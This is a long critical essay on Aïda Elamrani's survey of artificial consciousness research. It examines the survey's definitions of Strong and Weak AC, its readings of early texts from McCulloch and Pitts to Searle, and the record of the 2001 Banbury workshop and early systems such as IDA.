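# Aïda Elamrani's history of artificial consciousness research

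## Elamrani's survey and its account in outline

Artificial consciousness is a field of research on conscious machines. Researchers ask whether a computer or robot could have experiences, how one might build one that does, and what the attempt could teach about human minds. They also use the name for the systems they build or imagine. In the 2000s most of them said "machine consciousness" instead, and the two names are still largely interchangeable. The field is younger than computer science, neuroscience, psychology and philosophy, and borrows from all four.

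In March 2025 Aïda Elamrani, a philosopher of science in Paris, posted online a survey of the field titled *Introduction to Artificial Consciousness*. It opens with a history, in which Elamrani argues that artificial consciousness (AC) grew out of artificial intelligence and the scientific study of consciousness, and became a field of its own around 2001, after both had matured.

### The basic concepts

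In *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) asks readers to pinch the back of a hand and notice the sting. The sting is an example of phenomenal consciousness, the quality that experiences have for whoever is having them. Schwitzgebel defines it by example because researchers don't agree on a definition in terms of measurements, component concepts, or causes and effects.

Functional consciousness is the information processing that underlies consciousness, described without reference to how it feels. For example, a driver who sees a traffic light turn red can use information about the colour to brake, complain to a passenger, and later recall the junction. An engineer could describe this processing, and perhaps build it, without mentioning what red looks like. This leaves open whether a machine that did all of it would also have the felt experience of seeing red. Elamrani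 calls an AI system with felt experience Strong AC, and one that performs or simulates the functions without it Weak AC.

Elamrani builds on a 1995 paper by the philosopher Ned Block, who separated phenomenal consciousness, or feeling, from "access" consciousness, meaning information available for reasoning, speech and action. In *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) propose to reframe Block's distinction. They hope to unite sensory and cognitive theories of consciousness, since experiments support both. If they are right, Elamrani's classification of artificial systems would need revising, though the dates in the history would not change.

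Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. An alarm clock can run on springs or on a chip, because anything that keeps time and rings at a chosen hour is an alarm clock. Functionalists define pain in the same way, as whatever state is caused by bodily damage and makes a creature cry out, pull back and avoid the cause in future. On this view, silicon could fill that role as well as neurons could. A critic can accept this account of alarm clocks but reject it for pain, because a creature might have a state that fills the role and still feel nothing. Philosophers call this imaginary creature a zombie.

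Global workspace theory is an account of the functional side. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed it in 1988, and the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and colleagues turned it into a model of neurons in 1998. According to the theory, many specialised processes run in the brain at once, mostly outside awareness, and compete for limited space in a shared workspace. The workspace broadcasts the winning information to all the other processes, and this broadcast makes the information conscious. For example, at a loud party you may not notice a conversation across the room until someone in it mentions your name. You can then turn your head, recognise the voice, wonder what they were saying and bring it up later.

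Schwitzgebel calls this probably the leading scientific theory of consciousness. It also applies fairly easily to computers, because a program can broadcast information. By 2026 the discussion had reached commercial chatbots. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on a paper in which researchers at the AI company Anthropic describe a global workspace in language models.

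Attention schema theory, which the neuroscientist Michael Graziano proposed in 2013, starts from the body schema, the brain's rough, constantly updated model of where the limbs are. The body schema lets people scratch an ear with their eyes shut. Graziano proposed that the brain keeps a similar model of its own attention, which a reader uses when she notices her mind drifting and brings it back to the page. This model leaves out nearly all of the mechanism, including neurons and signals, and represents attention only as a sort of inner grasp that takes hold of things. According to the theory, people are convinced that they are aware because of this simplified picture.

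One can fairly ask whether the theory explains experience or only why people believe they have it. In 2020, Graziano and colleagues tried to combine the two theories into one standard model, in which the attention schema monitors and selects and the workspace broadcasts. Elamrani reports wide support for the proposal among invited commentators and cites the psychologist Susan Blackmore as one of them. Blackmore titled her commentary "But AST really is illusionism". Illusionism is the view that the felt quality of experience is a kind of illusion, and some readers may not expect support for a "standard model of consciousness" on those terms.

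### Elamrani's earlier work and the ASTOUND project

Elamrani had written on the subject before. With the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, Elamrani published a review in 2019 of tests that researchers had proposed for machine consciousness, sorting them by whether they look at a system's behaviour or its architecture. AI-PHI's *About*, the membership page of a Paris community for AI and philosophy that Elamrani co-founded, gives the author's affiliation as the Institut Jean Nicod at the École Normale Supérieure. So does the announcement of a talk in September 2023, Elamrani's *To what extent are machines conscious?*

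ASTOUND's *The Science of Consciousness* (2023) summarises a related talk that Elamrani gave at a conference in Taormina that May. By its account, Elamrani said that experts disagree on whether anyone could implement consciousness mechanically, and offered a compromise in which consciousness is a virtual reality that computational mechanisms implement. Elamrani similarly writes in the survey that progress in the field "highlights the computational nature of reality". An author who thinks this way will tend to look for the field's ancestors among the founders of computing, so the choice isn't neutral, though they may well be the right ancestors.

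ASTOUND, which published that summary, is a European research project, and Elamrani acknowledges its support for preliminary work on the survey. It began in December 2022 with €3.3 million from the European Union, according to *ASTOUND*, the European Innovation Council's project page. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists its aim as establishing "consciousness in machines" by building a chatbot based on attention schema theory. CORDIS's report on the first year, *Improving social competences of virtual agents through artificial consciousness*, describes a machine that would attribute a kind of consciousness to itself and to the people it talks to, and would use the attribution to predict their behaviour. The École Normale team's task was to detect biases in language that the system might pick up from its training data. ASTOUND's *Partners* lists Elamrani for philosophy of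 science and Graziano for theory of consciousness.

Elamrani worked on a project built around one of the theories in the survey, alongside the theory's inventor. Elamrani discloses the funding, and the connection doesn't make the history wrong, but it is a reason to check how much attention the survey gives each theory. The survey's timeline covers only global workspace theory and attention schema theory, from 1988 to 2023. Schwitzgebel names higher-order theory and integrated information theory as probably the best-known competitors to global workspace theory. In the part of the survey on current systems, Elamrani mentions higher-order theory only in passing and does not discuss integrated information theory.

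Elamrani's history also includes ASTOUND among the latest attempts to build attention schema theory into software. According to EIC, the project quickly changed direction after large language models reshaped the field. It ended up producing a conversational guide for museums and DIALOGIC, a platform for making complex documents easier to understand. In January 2026, DIALOGIC won a further grant to prepare it for the insurance business. EIC's page uses the term "awareness-inspired" AI, which is a much weaker claim than consciousness in machines.

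### What the survey sets out to do

Elamrani wrote the survey as a broad introduction with minimal technical detail, and a newcomer can follow most of it. It starts with the history and a set of definitions, then covers current systems, including the problem of testing them, followed by ethical risks and benefits. It ends with recommendations, mostly for research teams but with some for regulators.

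The history's stated purpose is only to give context and sort out terminology, but it also supports the survey's later conclusions. Elamrani opens the part on current systems by calling the start of artificial consciousness "a natural progression" from the maturity of its two parent fields. By the end, Elamrani calls the path to artificial consciousness "inevitable" and recommends guiding the research, since stopping it seems implausible. The stated reasons for this are mainly economic and geopolitical competition and the field's overlap with a wider change in how science understands humanity. Still, presenting the field as the product of two mature sciences makes the conclusion feel more natural than a history of false starts and lapsed funding would. Elamrani is aware that the record is messy, and writes elsewhere in the survey that the field has not followed "a smooth and consensual development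 path", which is slightly at odds with calling its start a natural progression.

In the survey's conclusion, Elamrani calls the historical review brief and says it was written "without aiming for an exhaustive account". A missing robot or conference is therefore not enough to fault the history. An omission matters if it would change one of Elamrani's claims, for example if the survey had left out an organised field that existed well before 2001, or a third parent that contributed as much as the other two.

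### The history in outline

The list below is a reconstruction that puts dates from different parts of Elamrani's survey in chronological order. Elamrani doesn't divide the history into formal periods.

- 1930s to 1960s: mathematicians and engineers found computing and cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.
- From the 1960s: philosophers develop functionalism, and critics, Block among them, argue that it leaves experience out.
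- From the late 1980s: consciousness science takes shape as an empirical field, with Baars's workspace theory in 1988 and Dehaene's neuronal version ten years later.
- 2001: researchers hold a workshop on machine consciousness, the event around which Elamrani places the start of the field.
- 2009: the field gets a journal, the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, which later became the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*.
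- Late 2010s onwards: researchers in deep learning, the branch of AI in which many-layered neural networks learn patterns from data, take up theories of consciousness.

Most of this is prehistory. The passage headed "Early History of Artificial Consciousness" has only three paragraphs, one of them about motives. Elamrani writes that the field has "always" been driven by two aims, using artificial systems to understand natural consciousness and building better AI by modelling it on human cognition. That is a broad claim for such a short passage. The list also has nothing between 2009 and the late 2010s. For those years, the survey's timeline lists theoretical work, including Graziano's proposal in 2013 and a book by Dehaene in 2014, but no attempts to build machines.

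Elamrani covers the deep-learning work much more fully. She starts with the "consciousness prior" of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which the survey dates to 2019, though Bengio first posted the paper in 2017. Bengio treats consciousness as a bottleneck in which attention picks a few items out of everything a system represents. Having to work with so few pushes the system towards abstract, reusable concepts that it can also put into words. In 2021 Andrew Wilterson and Graziano trained a neural network to steer its own visual attention, and found that it did much worse without an attention schema. In 2022 Bengio's team reported that a shared workspace helped a network's modules coordinate and improved its visual reasoning.

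None of these researchers claimed to have built something that feels. Bengio said that the prior does not directly address subjective perception, and Graziano conceded in 2017 that attention schema theory was "not yet specific enough to hand a blueprint to an engineer". Elamrani quotes both and concludes that all present systems are Weak AC.

They belong in the history anyway because Elamrani includes work that advances artificial consciousness even if the researchers didn't intend it to. Under that definition, plenty of research from the 1950s and 1960s would also qualify, which makes the starting date of 2001 harder to defend. That date fits much better if the field must consist of people who say they are studying machine consciousness and who have their own meetings and journal, but this narrower definition would exclude some of the recent work that Elamrani treats as the field's revival.

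Three kinds of evidence can test the account. The first is the founding texts on computing and mind, which Elamrani cites as precursors and which may or may not support it. The second is the records of early meetings and machines, where an organised field should have left traces. The third is publication counts over time, read alongside other reviews that divide the field's history differently.

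## What the survey takes from early texts on computing and mind

Elamrani traces artificial consciousness to two fields, artificial intelligence and the study of mind. Artificial intelligence contributed the distinction between strong and weak AI, roughly between machines that have minds and machines that only simulate them, and the study of mind contributed the distinction between phenomenal and functional consciousness. Elamrani crosses the two distinctions to get a table of four kinds of artificial consciousness, so her reading of the founding texts also affects how she classifies machines. Most of her readings are sound, but the texts show the two fields mixing much earlier than a story of two separate sciences would suggest.

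### The first artificial neurons

Elamrani traces neural networks to the study of brain signals. In 1929 the psychiatrist Hans Berger published recordings of the brain's electrical activity, which he made through the scalp using the technique now called EEG. Elamrani writes that the first artificial neurons arose "amid efforts to process and model these signals", and she cites a paper by the psychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts.

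*A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity* (McCulloch and Pitts, 1943) starts from the observation that a nerve cell either fires or doesn't, just as a statement in logic is either true or false. McCulloch and Pitts therefore treated each firing as a statement that the conditions for it had been met. Suppose a neuron needs two signals at once to fire. If two other neurons send it one signal each, it fires only when both are active, which gives the logical "and". If they send two signals each, either is enough, which gives "or". A connection that blocks firing gives "not". The paper never mentions EEG, and its only three references are to books on logic.

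With these parts they could build a network to a given specification. One of their examples models an illusion in which a brief cold touch feels hot but a longer one feels only cold. In the network, a "cold" neuron fires if the skin's cold receptor was active at both of the last two time steps. A "heat" neuron fires if the heat receptor was active one step ago, or if the cold receptor was active three steps ago and had stopped by the next step. A brief touch therefore sets off only the heat neuron, while a longer one sets off the cold neuron without setting off the heat neuron first.

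The historian Tara Abraham traces the model's origins in *(Physio)logical Circuits* (2002). She recounts that McCulloch remembered giving up on a logic of verbs in 1923 and looking instead for a "psychon", the smallest possible mental event, which either happened or didn't. Around 1929 he realised that nerve impulses fitted the description. Pitts had taught himself logic, by one account after hiding from a gang in a library at twelve and spending three days there with Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*. Both men also admired Alan Turing's 1936 paper, which described an imaginary machine that computes in very simple steps.

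The EEG claim has some basis. Abraham reports that in the 1930s McCulloch spent years at Yale applying strychnine to small patches of animals' brains and recording the electrical spikes that appeared elsewhere, to find out which areas were connected. So he knew brain recordings well, and they may have influenced how he thought about networks. But the artificial neuron itself came from logic, along with what physiologists already knew about single nerve cells.

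McCulloch and Pitts also addressed the mind, identifying the psychon with the activity of a single neuron and holding that activity in the network realises every idea and sensation. Elamrani places their paper on the AI side of her history, but it would fit just as well on the side concerned with the mind. She uses Turing's 1936 paper on both sides, first as a basis for electronic computers and then for computational theories of mind.

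### Cybernetics and the order of events

Elamrani introduces cybernetics with the word "Meanwhile", after describing the Dartmouth summer project of 1956 and a 1969 book by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. Her source is a 1965 edition of *Cybernetics*, which the mathematician Norbert Wiener first published in 1948. A newcomer could easily conclude that cybernetics developed alongside AI in the 1960s, though it predates AI.

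The 1943 paper already contains feedback, the central idea of cybernetics. McCulloch and Pitts wrote that a system behaves purposively if it responds to a difference between its input and its internal activity by reducing it. They added that living things have many such systems, which serve "homeostasis, appetition and attention". Abraham notes that historians and scientists often call the paper a landmark of cybernetics as well as a foundation of AI.

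Elamrani lists cybernetics among AI's sources at the start of her history, so this is mostly a problem of arrangement, but it affects the two-parents argument. Wiener's subtitle was *Or Control and Communication in the Animal and the Machine*, and cyberneticians studied brains and mechanisms together. Putting cybernetics back in the 1940s makes AI and the computational study of mind look more like fields that began together, separated and later reconnected than like separate fields that first joined in the 1990s.

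The Dartmouth proposal fits Elamrani's account better, because AI under that name did begin without consciousness on its agenda. She dates the term "artificial intelligence" to the 1956 meeting, though the organisers had already used it in their 1955 proposal. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Their seven topics included neuron nets, language and self-improvement, but not consciousness.

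### Early writing on conscious machines

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, set aside the question "Can machines think?" as too vague and replaced it with an imitation game, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person through typed conversation. He also answered an objection from the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who had said that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that nobody can check other people's feelings either, so anyone who infers that other people have minds from what they say and do should accept the same evidence from a machine.

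Elamrani leaves this exchange out of the history and mentions Turing's view of consciousness only later, in her discussion of tests. There she quotes him as saying that the mysteries of consciousness "need not be solved" before his question can be answered. The quotation is close in meaning but not exact. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing wrote, a little more cautiously, "I do not think these mysteries necessarily need to be solved".

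Elamrani's survey omits William Grey Walter, a British pioneer of EEG who built small wheeled robots in the late 1940s, each with a light sensor, a touch sensor and two electronic valves standing in for nerve cells. Her sentence about EEG and artificial neurons suits him much better than McCulloch and Pitts. When one of his "tortoises" met its own lamp in a mirror, it flickered and jigged about. Walter wrote in 1950 that in an animal, people might take such behaviour as evidence of some self-awareness. There is a much simpler explanation, since the robot approached lights and its lamp went off when it found one. The episode mainly shows how early people raised the question of whether machines could be self-aware.

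In a 1964 essay on whether robots are machines or artificially created life, the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a robot with the same psychological organisation as a person and asked whether it was conscious. He thought that no discovery could settle this and that people would have to decide whether to extend the word "conscious" to robots. He favoured doing so, and compared discrimination based on what a body is made of to discrimination based on skin colour.

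The survey's most awkward omission is Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers. In "Matter, Mind and Models", a 1965 essay he reprinted in a 1968 collection, Minsky argued that people answer questions about themselves by consulting a model of themselves. This model has a physical part and a mental part that don't fit together well, so people insist that mind and body are different things. Minsky expected intelligent machines to be just as confused and stubborn about it. Attention schema theory, which the survey covers at length, also relies on a simplified self-model, but the survey doesn't mention that Minsky had published a closely related idea nearly fifty years before Graziano.

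Elamrani writes that researchers began to tackle consciousness in artificial systems "more openly" by the late 1990s, which allows for earlier discussion. A few scattered essays and two-valve robots don't amount to a field, but they show that people could take up the question before the two sciences matured.

### Functionalism and its critics

Elamrani begins her account of the study of mind with a different paper by Putnam, published in 1967. In it, he argued that pain is a state of a creature's whole organisation and that an octopus could share it with a human despite having a very different brain. She describes his argument correctly, but her account of Ned Block's reply is less precise.

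In 1978 Block imagined a human body with a crowd of little men in its head, and then a version in which the people of China did the same job by radio. In Elamrani's account, the little men play the roles of neurons, and the population is a hundred billion, about the number of neurons in a brain. Block used a billion people, and each little man carried out one entry in a table of instructions that specified what to do and which state to switch to, given the current state and input. Putnam had described minds with tables of this kind, so they were the natural target. Block's conclusion was also milder than the one Elamrani reports. He said there was a prima facie doubt about whether such a system felt anything, and that functionalists needed to give a reason to set the doubt aside.

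Elamrani then turns to the philosopher David Chalmers and the "hard problem", the question of why information processing comes with any experience at all. She cites his 1996 book, *The Conscious Mind*, although he had set out the problem in a paper the year before. She leaves out an argument in the book that is important for machine consciousness. Chalmers thought that zombies, beings that work exactly like people but have no experience, are conceivable. But he also argued that the laws of nature in our world probably rule them out, so that a silicon system with the right organisation would be conscious. He defended a version of strong AI even though he took the hard problem very seriously.

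Bernard Baars's 1988 book on the global workspace is the survey's first milestone in the new science of consciousness. Baars took the idea, which became the field's best-known theory, partly from AI. In the 1970s, programmers working on speech recognition had built systems in which many specialist programs shared their guesses on a common "blackboard". Elamrani doesn't mention this connection. It would have supported her argument that AI and consciousness science belong together, but it also makes it harder to treat them as separate until the 1990s.

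### The Chinese Room

In his best-known thought experiment, published in 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a stock of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The person looks up the characters by shape in the rulebook and passes back other characters, which are sensible answers. To those outside, somebody in the room seems to understand Chinese, but the person inside doesn't understand a word. A computer also follows rules about symbols, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

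In *Progress in machine consciousness*, the computer scientist David Gamez (2008) offers two replies to Searle's Chinese room argument. The first is to link the symbols to something that isn't a symbol, such as images or sounds, so that the system could connect the character for "horse" with horses. Searle could answer that the images reach the room as more symbols. Gamez's second reply is that Searle thinks the physical brain causes consciousness, and a computer is a physical object too. Until we know how the brain causes consciousness, we can't say that a computer's physical makeup is the wrong kind. That seems right, but it concedes much of Searle's point, because consciousness would then depend on the hardware and not on the program alone.

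Searle aimed the argument at a claim he called strong AI, whose definition Gamez quotes at length. Under weak AI, a computer is a powerful tool for testing ideas about the mind. Under strong AI, a suitably programmed computer literally has a mind, and so "the programs are themselves the explanations" of how minds work. Two researchers could run the same program and disagree about which description applied. One would treat it as a model and compare its output with data from people, while the other would say it was already a mind.

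Elamrani quotes Searle on tools and on understanding but omits the part about explanation, then uses "Strong AI" to mean systems that genuinely understand. Her terms Strong and Weak AC closely follow this usage, and she cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth and the roboticist Owen Holland for them. Her bibliography gives only the title "Machine consciousness", the year 2003 and the University of Sussex for the Holland reference, which could be either the volume Holland edited that year or Holland's chapter of the same title, listed in the university's repository.

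Seth was much closer to Searle. In *The strength of weak artificial consciousness* (2009), he wrote that researchers can interpret machine consciousness as an instantiation of consciousness or as a simulation of it. He preferred simulation because models of brain mechanisms might explain why experience has the structure it has. Treating a model as conscious in its own right would hinder this explanation, because researchers would be using the same model both as a case of consciousness and as a tool for finding out what consciousness is, and they could put off comparing it with real brains indefinitely.

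Seth uses "weak" to describe what researchers are trying to do, which they can be asked about, while Elamrani uses it to describe a machine's lack of experience, which nobody yet knows how to check. She mixes the two senses when she argues that all present systems are Weak AC. She gives technical reasons, such as the differences between attention in brains and in software, but she also relies on the disclaimers by Bengio and others, which show only that the systems are weak in Seth's sense. The systems could still have experiences their builders didn't intend, since Elamrani accepts that AI developers might create artificial consciousness by accident.

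### The four kinds of artificial consciousness

The table below follows Elamrani's and adds one example throughout, a camera-connected program that prints "I see red" when someone holds up a tomato.

| | Functional consciousness | Phenomenal consciousness |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong AI** | *Carries out the functions of consciousness at a human level.* The program uses the colour in everything a person would, including memory, choices, moods and puzzled talk about what red is like. Whether it feels anything is open. | *Has experience.* The program sees red as people do, and its report is true. |
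| **Weak AI** | *Simulates the functions without having them.* The program matches pixel values to a colour name and prints a stock sentence. | *Simulates experience without having it.* The program contains a map of human colour experience, with red near orange and far from green, and can predict which shades people will confuse. It feels nothing. |

The program prints the same sentence in all four cells, so nobody could tell which cell it belongs in by reading its output. Inspecting the code would help with the bottom row, but less with the top row.

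Elamrani counts both weak cells as Weak AC and the strong phenomenal cell as Strong AC. The label for the strong functional cell depends on what experience requires. If carrying out the right functions is enough, every machine in that cell is Strong AC, and the two strong cells contain the same machines. If experience also requires something else, such as living tissue, a machine could do everything a person does with red and still be Weak AC. Two engineers could therefore agree about a machine's program and behaviour but disagree about its label.

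Seth has since become a leading defender of the view that something else is needed. His *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* connects consciousness to life. *On Anil Seth's "Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism"*, a critical commentary on the blog Meditations on Digital Minds, calls it probably the most developed case of its kind and says Seth still allows for conscious AI if the system is "in some relevant sense alive". Chalmers would put the program on the other side. The question in Elamrani's table is whether full functional performance "entails" experience, and Chalmers would say that it doesn't logically but probably does under the laws of nature. That is enough to make the program Strong AC, so the table should cover natural laws as well as logical entailment.

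The border between the two functional cells isn't sharp either. A program that simulates addition actually adds, whereas one that simulates a storm doesn't get anyone wet. Attention and memory may be more like addition, since a program that simulates storing a colour and using it later has stored the colour and used it. Elamrani seems drawn to this view, because she writes in her table that weak functional systems don't carry out the functions, but in her text that they compute them. A functionalist would probably say that these systems do a small part of what a person does, which makes the difference between the cells one of degree.

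### What "artificial" means

To define the field, Elamrani draws on Herbert Simon's 1969 book, *The Sciences of the Artificial*. Simon gave four marks of artificial things: people make them; they may imitate the appearance of natural things while lacking some of the reality; one can describe them by their functions, goals and adaptation; and people often discuss them in terms of what they should do as well as what they do. Elamrani defines artificial consciousness as AI that imitates the appearance of conscious processing "without necessarily achieving the reality". Strong AC can seem an odd fit for this definition because it does have the reality.

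Simon and Elamrani don't contradict each other, because Simon wrote "may" and Elamrani wrote "necessarily". An imitation can turn out to be real. Simon noted that people call coloured glass an artificial sapphire, but call a factory-made stone with a sapphire's chemistry synthetic. In those terms, Weak AC is artificial and Strong AC is synthetic. Elamrani comes close to this distinction when she uses "synthetic phenomenology" for engineered experience in any material and makes Strong AC the part of it that runs on AI.

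The word "imitate" raises a harder problem. Gamez mentions Chalmers's suggestion that even thermostats may have simple conscious states. Suppose an AI system had a simple experience of this kind, nothing like a human one, and copied none of the processing that goes with consciousness in people. It would be Strong AC, since it is AI with experience, but it wouldn't be artificial consciousness under the definition taken from Simon. Elamrani could fix this by dropping imitation from the definition of Strong AC and keeping only Simon's first mark, that people made it.

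### Gamez's four areas

Gamez had sorted the same research differently in 2008, by what the researchers were trying to reproduce:

- MC1: the outward behaviour that goes with consciousness. A huge table of prepared answers about red would do.
- MC2: the mental abilities that go with it, such as imagination or emotion. The program might call up a red tomato with the camera switched off.
- MC3: an architecture that some theory links to consciousness in humans, such as a global workspace that broadcasts the colour to the program's other parts.
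- MC4: experience itself.

A project can belong to several areas at once. Assigning it to any of the first three doesn't require solving the hard problem, and only MC4 involves the uncertainty of the strong functional cell. The scheme also has a separate category for architecture, which Elamrani's table lacks, although most of the recent systems she describes are attempts to build an architecture.

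Gamez first matches MC4 with Searle's strong AI and the other three areas with weak AI. He then points out that the match isn't exact, because many philosophers think a mind can exist without phenomenal consciousness. His example is a robot that ties its symbols to what it senses, and so might literally understand them while feeling nothing. He doesn't quite keep to this when he discusses the Chinese Room, which he treats as an attack on MC4 alone, even though Searle's argument was about understanding, which this robot would have.

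Elamrani's labels also fit the robot poorly. It would belong in the strong functional cell if it worked at a human level, but without experience it would count as Weak AC. The program that matches pixels to a colour name gets the same label, even though only the robot would know what "red" means.

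## What records of meetings and machines show about the field's beginnings

Elamrani dates the start of artificial consciousness as an organised field to a workshop called "Can a Machine be Conscious?", held in May 2001 at the Banbury Center on Long Island. At least three participants wrote about the workshop, and its programme survives.

### The Banbury workshop

*Can a Machine Be Conscious?* (2001), the Swartz Foundation's programme for a meeting on 13 to 16 May, lists nineteen talks. About half the titles mention machines, robots or software, and most of the others are about brains and minds. The speakers included Block, Chalmers, Baars and Dehaene. The organisers were Chalmers, the neuroscientist Christof Koch, the engineers Rod Goodman and Owen Holland, and Jerry Swartz, whose foundation sponsored the meeting.

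The philosopher Eric Dietrich, in *Banbury Bound, or Can a machine be conscious?* (2001), counted four philosophers, ten or eleven neuroscientists and psychologists, and six or seven computer scientists and engineers at the meeting. Both of the disciplines that the field is thought to have come from were therefore represented. Dietrich recalls that every day ended with the same problem. Someone would propose that consciousness consists of, say, combining complex information into a whole, and the others could imagine a computer doing that and feeling nothing. Some proposals, such as selfhood and awareness, escaped this objection only because they were as mysterious as consciousness itself.

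One talk was about a program that played a game of capturing desert oases with camels. The engineer Demetri Psaltis and a student, Greg Billock, had given it an "awareness window", a limited part of the board on which it concentrated its calculations. The program missed most of the game if the window was too small, and ran so slowly that it missed its turns if the window was too large. The philosopher Andy Clark asked whether the window made the computer conscious, and Psaltis said not yet, because it still needed integration. There was a moment of silence after Koch suggested that the first conscious computer might hardly differ from the ones before it, as was presumably true of the first conscious animal.

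Holland described the end of the workshop in the *Editorial Introduction* (2003) to a journal issue on machine consciousness. Koch, the chair, asked who would now answer yes to the workshop's question, and all but one of about twenty people raised a hand. Holland wrote that the result astonished everyone, and he took it as a sign that machine consciousness had become "a real possibility". He admitted that nobody had asked the question at the start, so the vote can't show that anyone changed their mind.

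The organisers had also chosen whom to invite, and scientists who thought the idea absurd had little reason to come. A "yes" could also mean several things. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who contributed to the same journal issue, wrote in *Can a machine be conscious? How?* that the answer depends entirely on what "machine" means. He thought it was almost certainly no for toasters, cars and the computers of the time. Anyone who believes that brains produce consciousness by physical means already has a reason to think some artificial device could do so too, even before hearing any of the talks. The vote is good evidence that respected researchers were willing to say in front of one another that a machine could be conscious, which matters for the history of the field, but it is weak evidence about whether one could be.

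### Koch's report and later view

Elamrani quotes Koch's 2001 account of the consensus, that "in principle, one day computers or robots could be conscious". In *Machine consciousness: Fact or fiction?* (2014), the engineer Igor Aleksander, another Banbury speaker, quotes Koch's final report that the participants knew of "no fundamental law or principle" that forbids subjective feelings in things that people design or evolve. This claim is weaker, because people who have no idea how consciousness arises could truthfully make it.

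Koch later became much more doubtful about computers, but in *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, Koch and Tononi (2008) still answered yes, in theory and eventually. They based this on integrated information theory, according to which a system is conscious to the extent that it generates information as a whole, beyond what its parts generate separately. A camera with a million light sensors can be in an enormous number of states, but each sensor works independently, so by this measure the camera is no more conscious than one sensor. A person who sees a picture, by contrast, can't experience its colours separately from its shapes.

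The theory applies to physical circuits, so a program can't make up for the wrong hardware. The announcement of a later Santa Fe Institute lecture, *Consciousness in Biological and Artificial Brains*, reports Koch's view that digital brains will never have experiences like ours, however closely their software copies the brain. In 2019 Koch told GeekWire that a computer's claim to be conscious would be "the ultimate deepfake", though he made a possible exception for hardware with connections like those of living neurons. With that exception he could still raise his hand for "machines", but he could no longer agree to the sentence about computers that Elamrani quotes, at least for today's computers.

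### Machines before Banbury

Elamrani writes that by the late 1990s researchers were working more openly on consciousness in artificial systems, but she cites no work from that decade to support this. The earliest systems she names in this part of the history come from 2003 publications. She could have cited the Intelligent Distribution Agent (IDA), which the cognitive scientist Stan Franklin and his group at the University of Memphis designed in the late 1990s to find new postings for US Navy sailors. IDA discussed sailors' preferences with them by email, a job previously done by human advisers.

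Gamez explains that IDA consisted of many small programs called codelets, each with a narrow task. Some monitored for events that needed attention, such as a sailor refusing a job. When a codelet detected one, it joined others that held the relevant data, and this coalition competed with other coalitions. The winner's information went out to all the codelets, some of which might then act on it. This design implemented Baars's global workspace in software. IDA also had simple versions of emotions, including guilt when a sailor's orders were late.

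*Realizing "Consciousness" in Software Agents*, a Memphis dissertation, presents the group's framework for such agents as the first implementation of Baars's theory. In the title of his Banbury talk, Franklin said that the group had a "conscious" agent running, but when it came to how conscious it was, he wrote "I don't know". The abstract is more guarded. In *"Conscious" Software Agents*, Franklin wrote that IDA "is to act as" an employment agent and that the technology would automate such work "if successful". So a version was running by 2001, but it may not yet have been doing the job. Franklin put "conscious" in quotation marks because he meant only that IDA implemented the theory, and he left open whether it felt anything. The quotation marks are a partial defence against Dietrich's complaint about "hopeful naming" in AI, where programmers name part of a program after the ability they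 want it to have.

The robot Cog is a less clear example. Rodney Brooks and colleagues described it in 1998 as a humanoid with a head, torso and arms, four cameras, microphones and touch sensors. They didn't present it as research on consciousness, but the philosopher Daniel Dennett had argued in 1997 that it might come to have experiences. Cog could perform many human behaviours one at a time, but they interfered with each other when its systems ran together. Cog is better evidence that philosophers were discussing the consciousness of particular robots than that engineers were trying to produce it.

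Some people had started earlier. Gamez describes a 1989 design for a conscious machine by the writer Angel, which as far as Gamez knew nobody had tried to build. In *Models Consciousness* (2004), a set of lecture slides, Aleksander traces his own work on the possibility to a 1992 public lecture and his 1996 book *Impossible Minds*. Elamrani's "late 90s" is therefore slightly late for the first work, but it may be right for when researchers began to work on machine consciousness openly. Aleksander recalled in 2014 that even fifteen years earlier, people would have regarded a computational approach to consciousness as philosophical ignorance or "perhaps sheer charlatanism".

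### The meetings of 2001 to 2008

Gamez lists ten meetings on machine consciousness. His article went online in June 2007, so the last was still to come. Other records add some details:

- Cold Spring Harbor, 2001: the Banbury workshop.
- Skövde, Sweden, 2001: Aleksander introduced his axioms of consciousness here.
- Memphis, 2002: the date is probably a mistake for 2003.
- Birmingham, UK, 2003: a workshop under the European Science Foundation.
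- Turin, 2003: a workshop of Exystence, a European research network.
- Antwerp, 2004: this ran in parallel with a conference on consciousness science.
- Hertfordshire, UK, 2005: a two-day symposium at an AI convention.
- Lesvos, Greece, 2006.
- Washington, 2007.
- San Luis, Brazil, 2008.

Gamez's list of meetings probably gives the wrong year for Memphis. The Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness' *Models and Mechanisms of Consciousness* (2003) is the programme of a conference held there from 30 May to 2 June 2003. It includes a symposium on computational models with three speakers, including Aleksander, whose own list of meetings also puts Memphis in 2003. Gamez may have copied the year from AISB's *Proceedings of the Symposium on Next Generation Approaches to Machine Consciousness* (2005), which gives the same wrong year in a list that matches the first six entries in his.

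The Memphis meeting was an afternoon session at a consciousness conference, and the Hertfordshire meeting was one of ten symposia at the convention of AISB, a British society for AI research. This makes the field look smaller than a list of ten meetings suggests. It also supports Elamrani's account that the field came from both consciousness science and AI better than the founding texts do, since the new field met at conferences of both.

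The list omits a 2005 workshop whose organisers, according to Conscious Robots' *International Workshop on Artificial Consciousness* (2007), thought the field was concentrating on how consciousness controls behaviour and leaving the hard problem aside. It also lacks a workshop held at Nokia's research centre in Helsinki in August 2008, which Gamez could not have included. Aleksander gave the opening speech there, according to Conscious Robots' *Nokia Workshop on Machine Consciousness 2008* (2008), seven years after speaking at Banbury.

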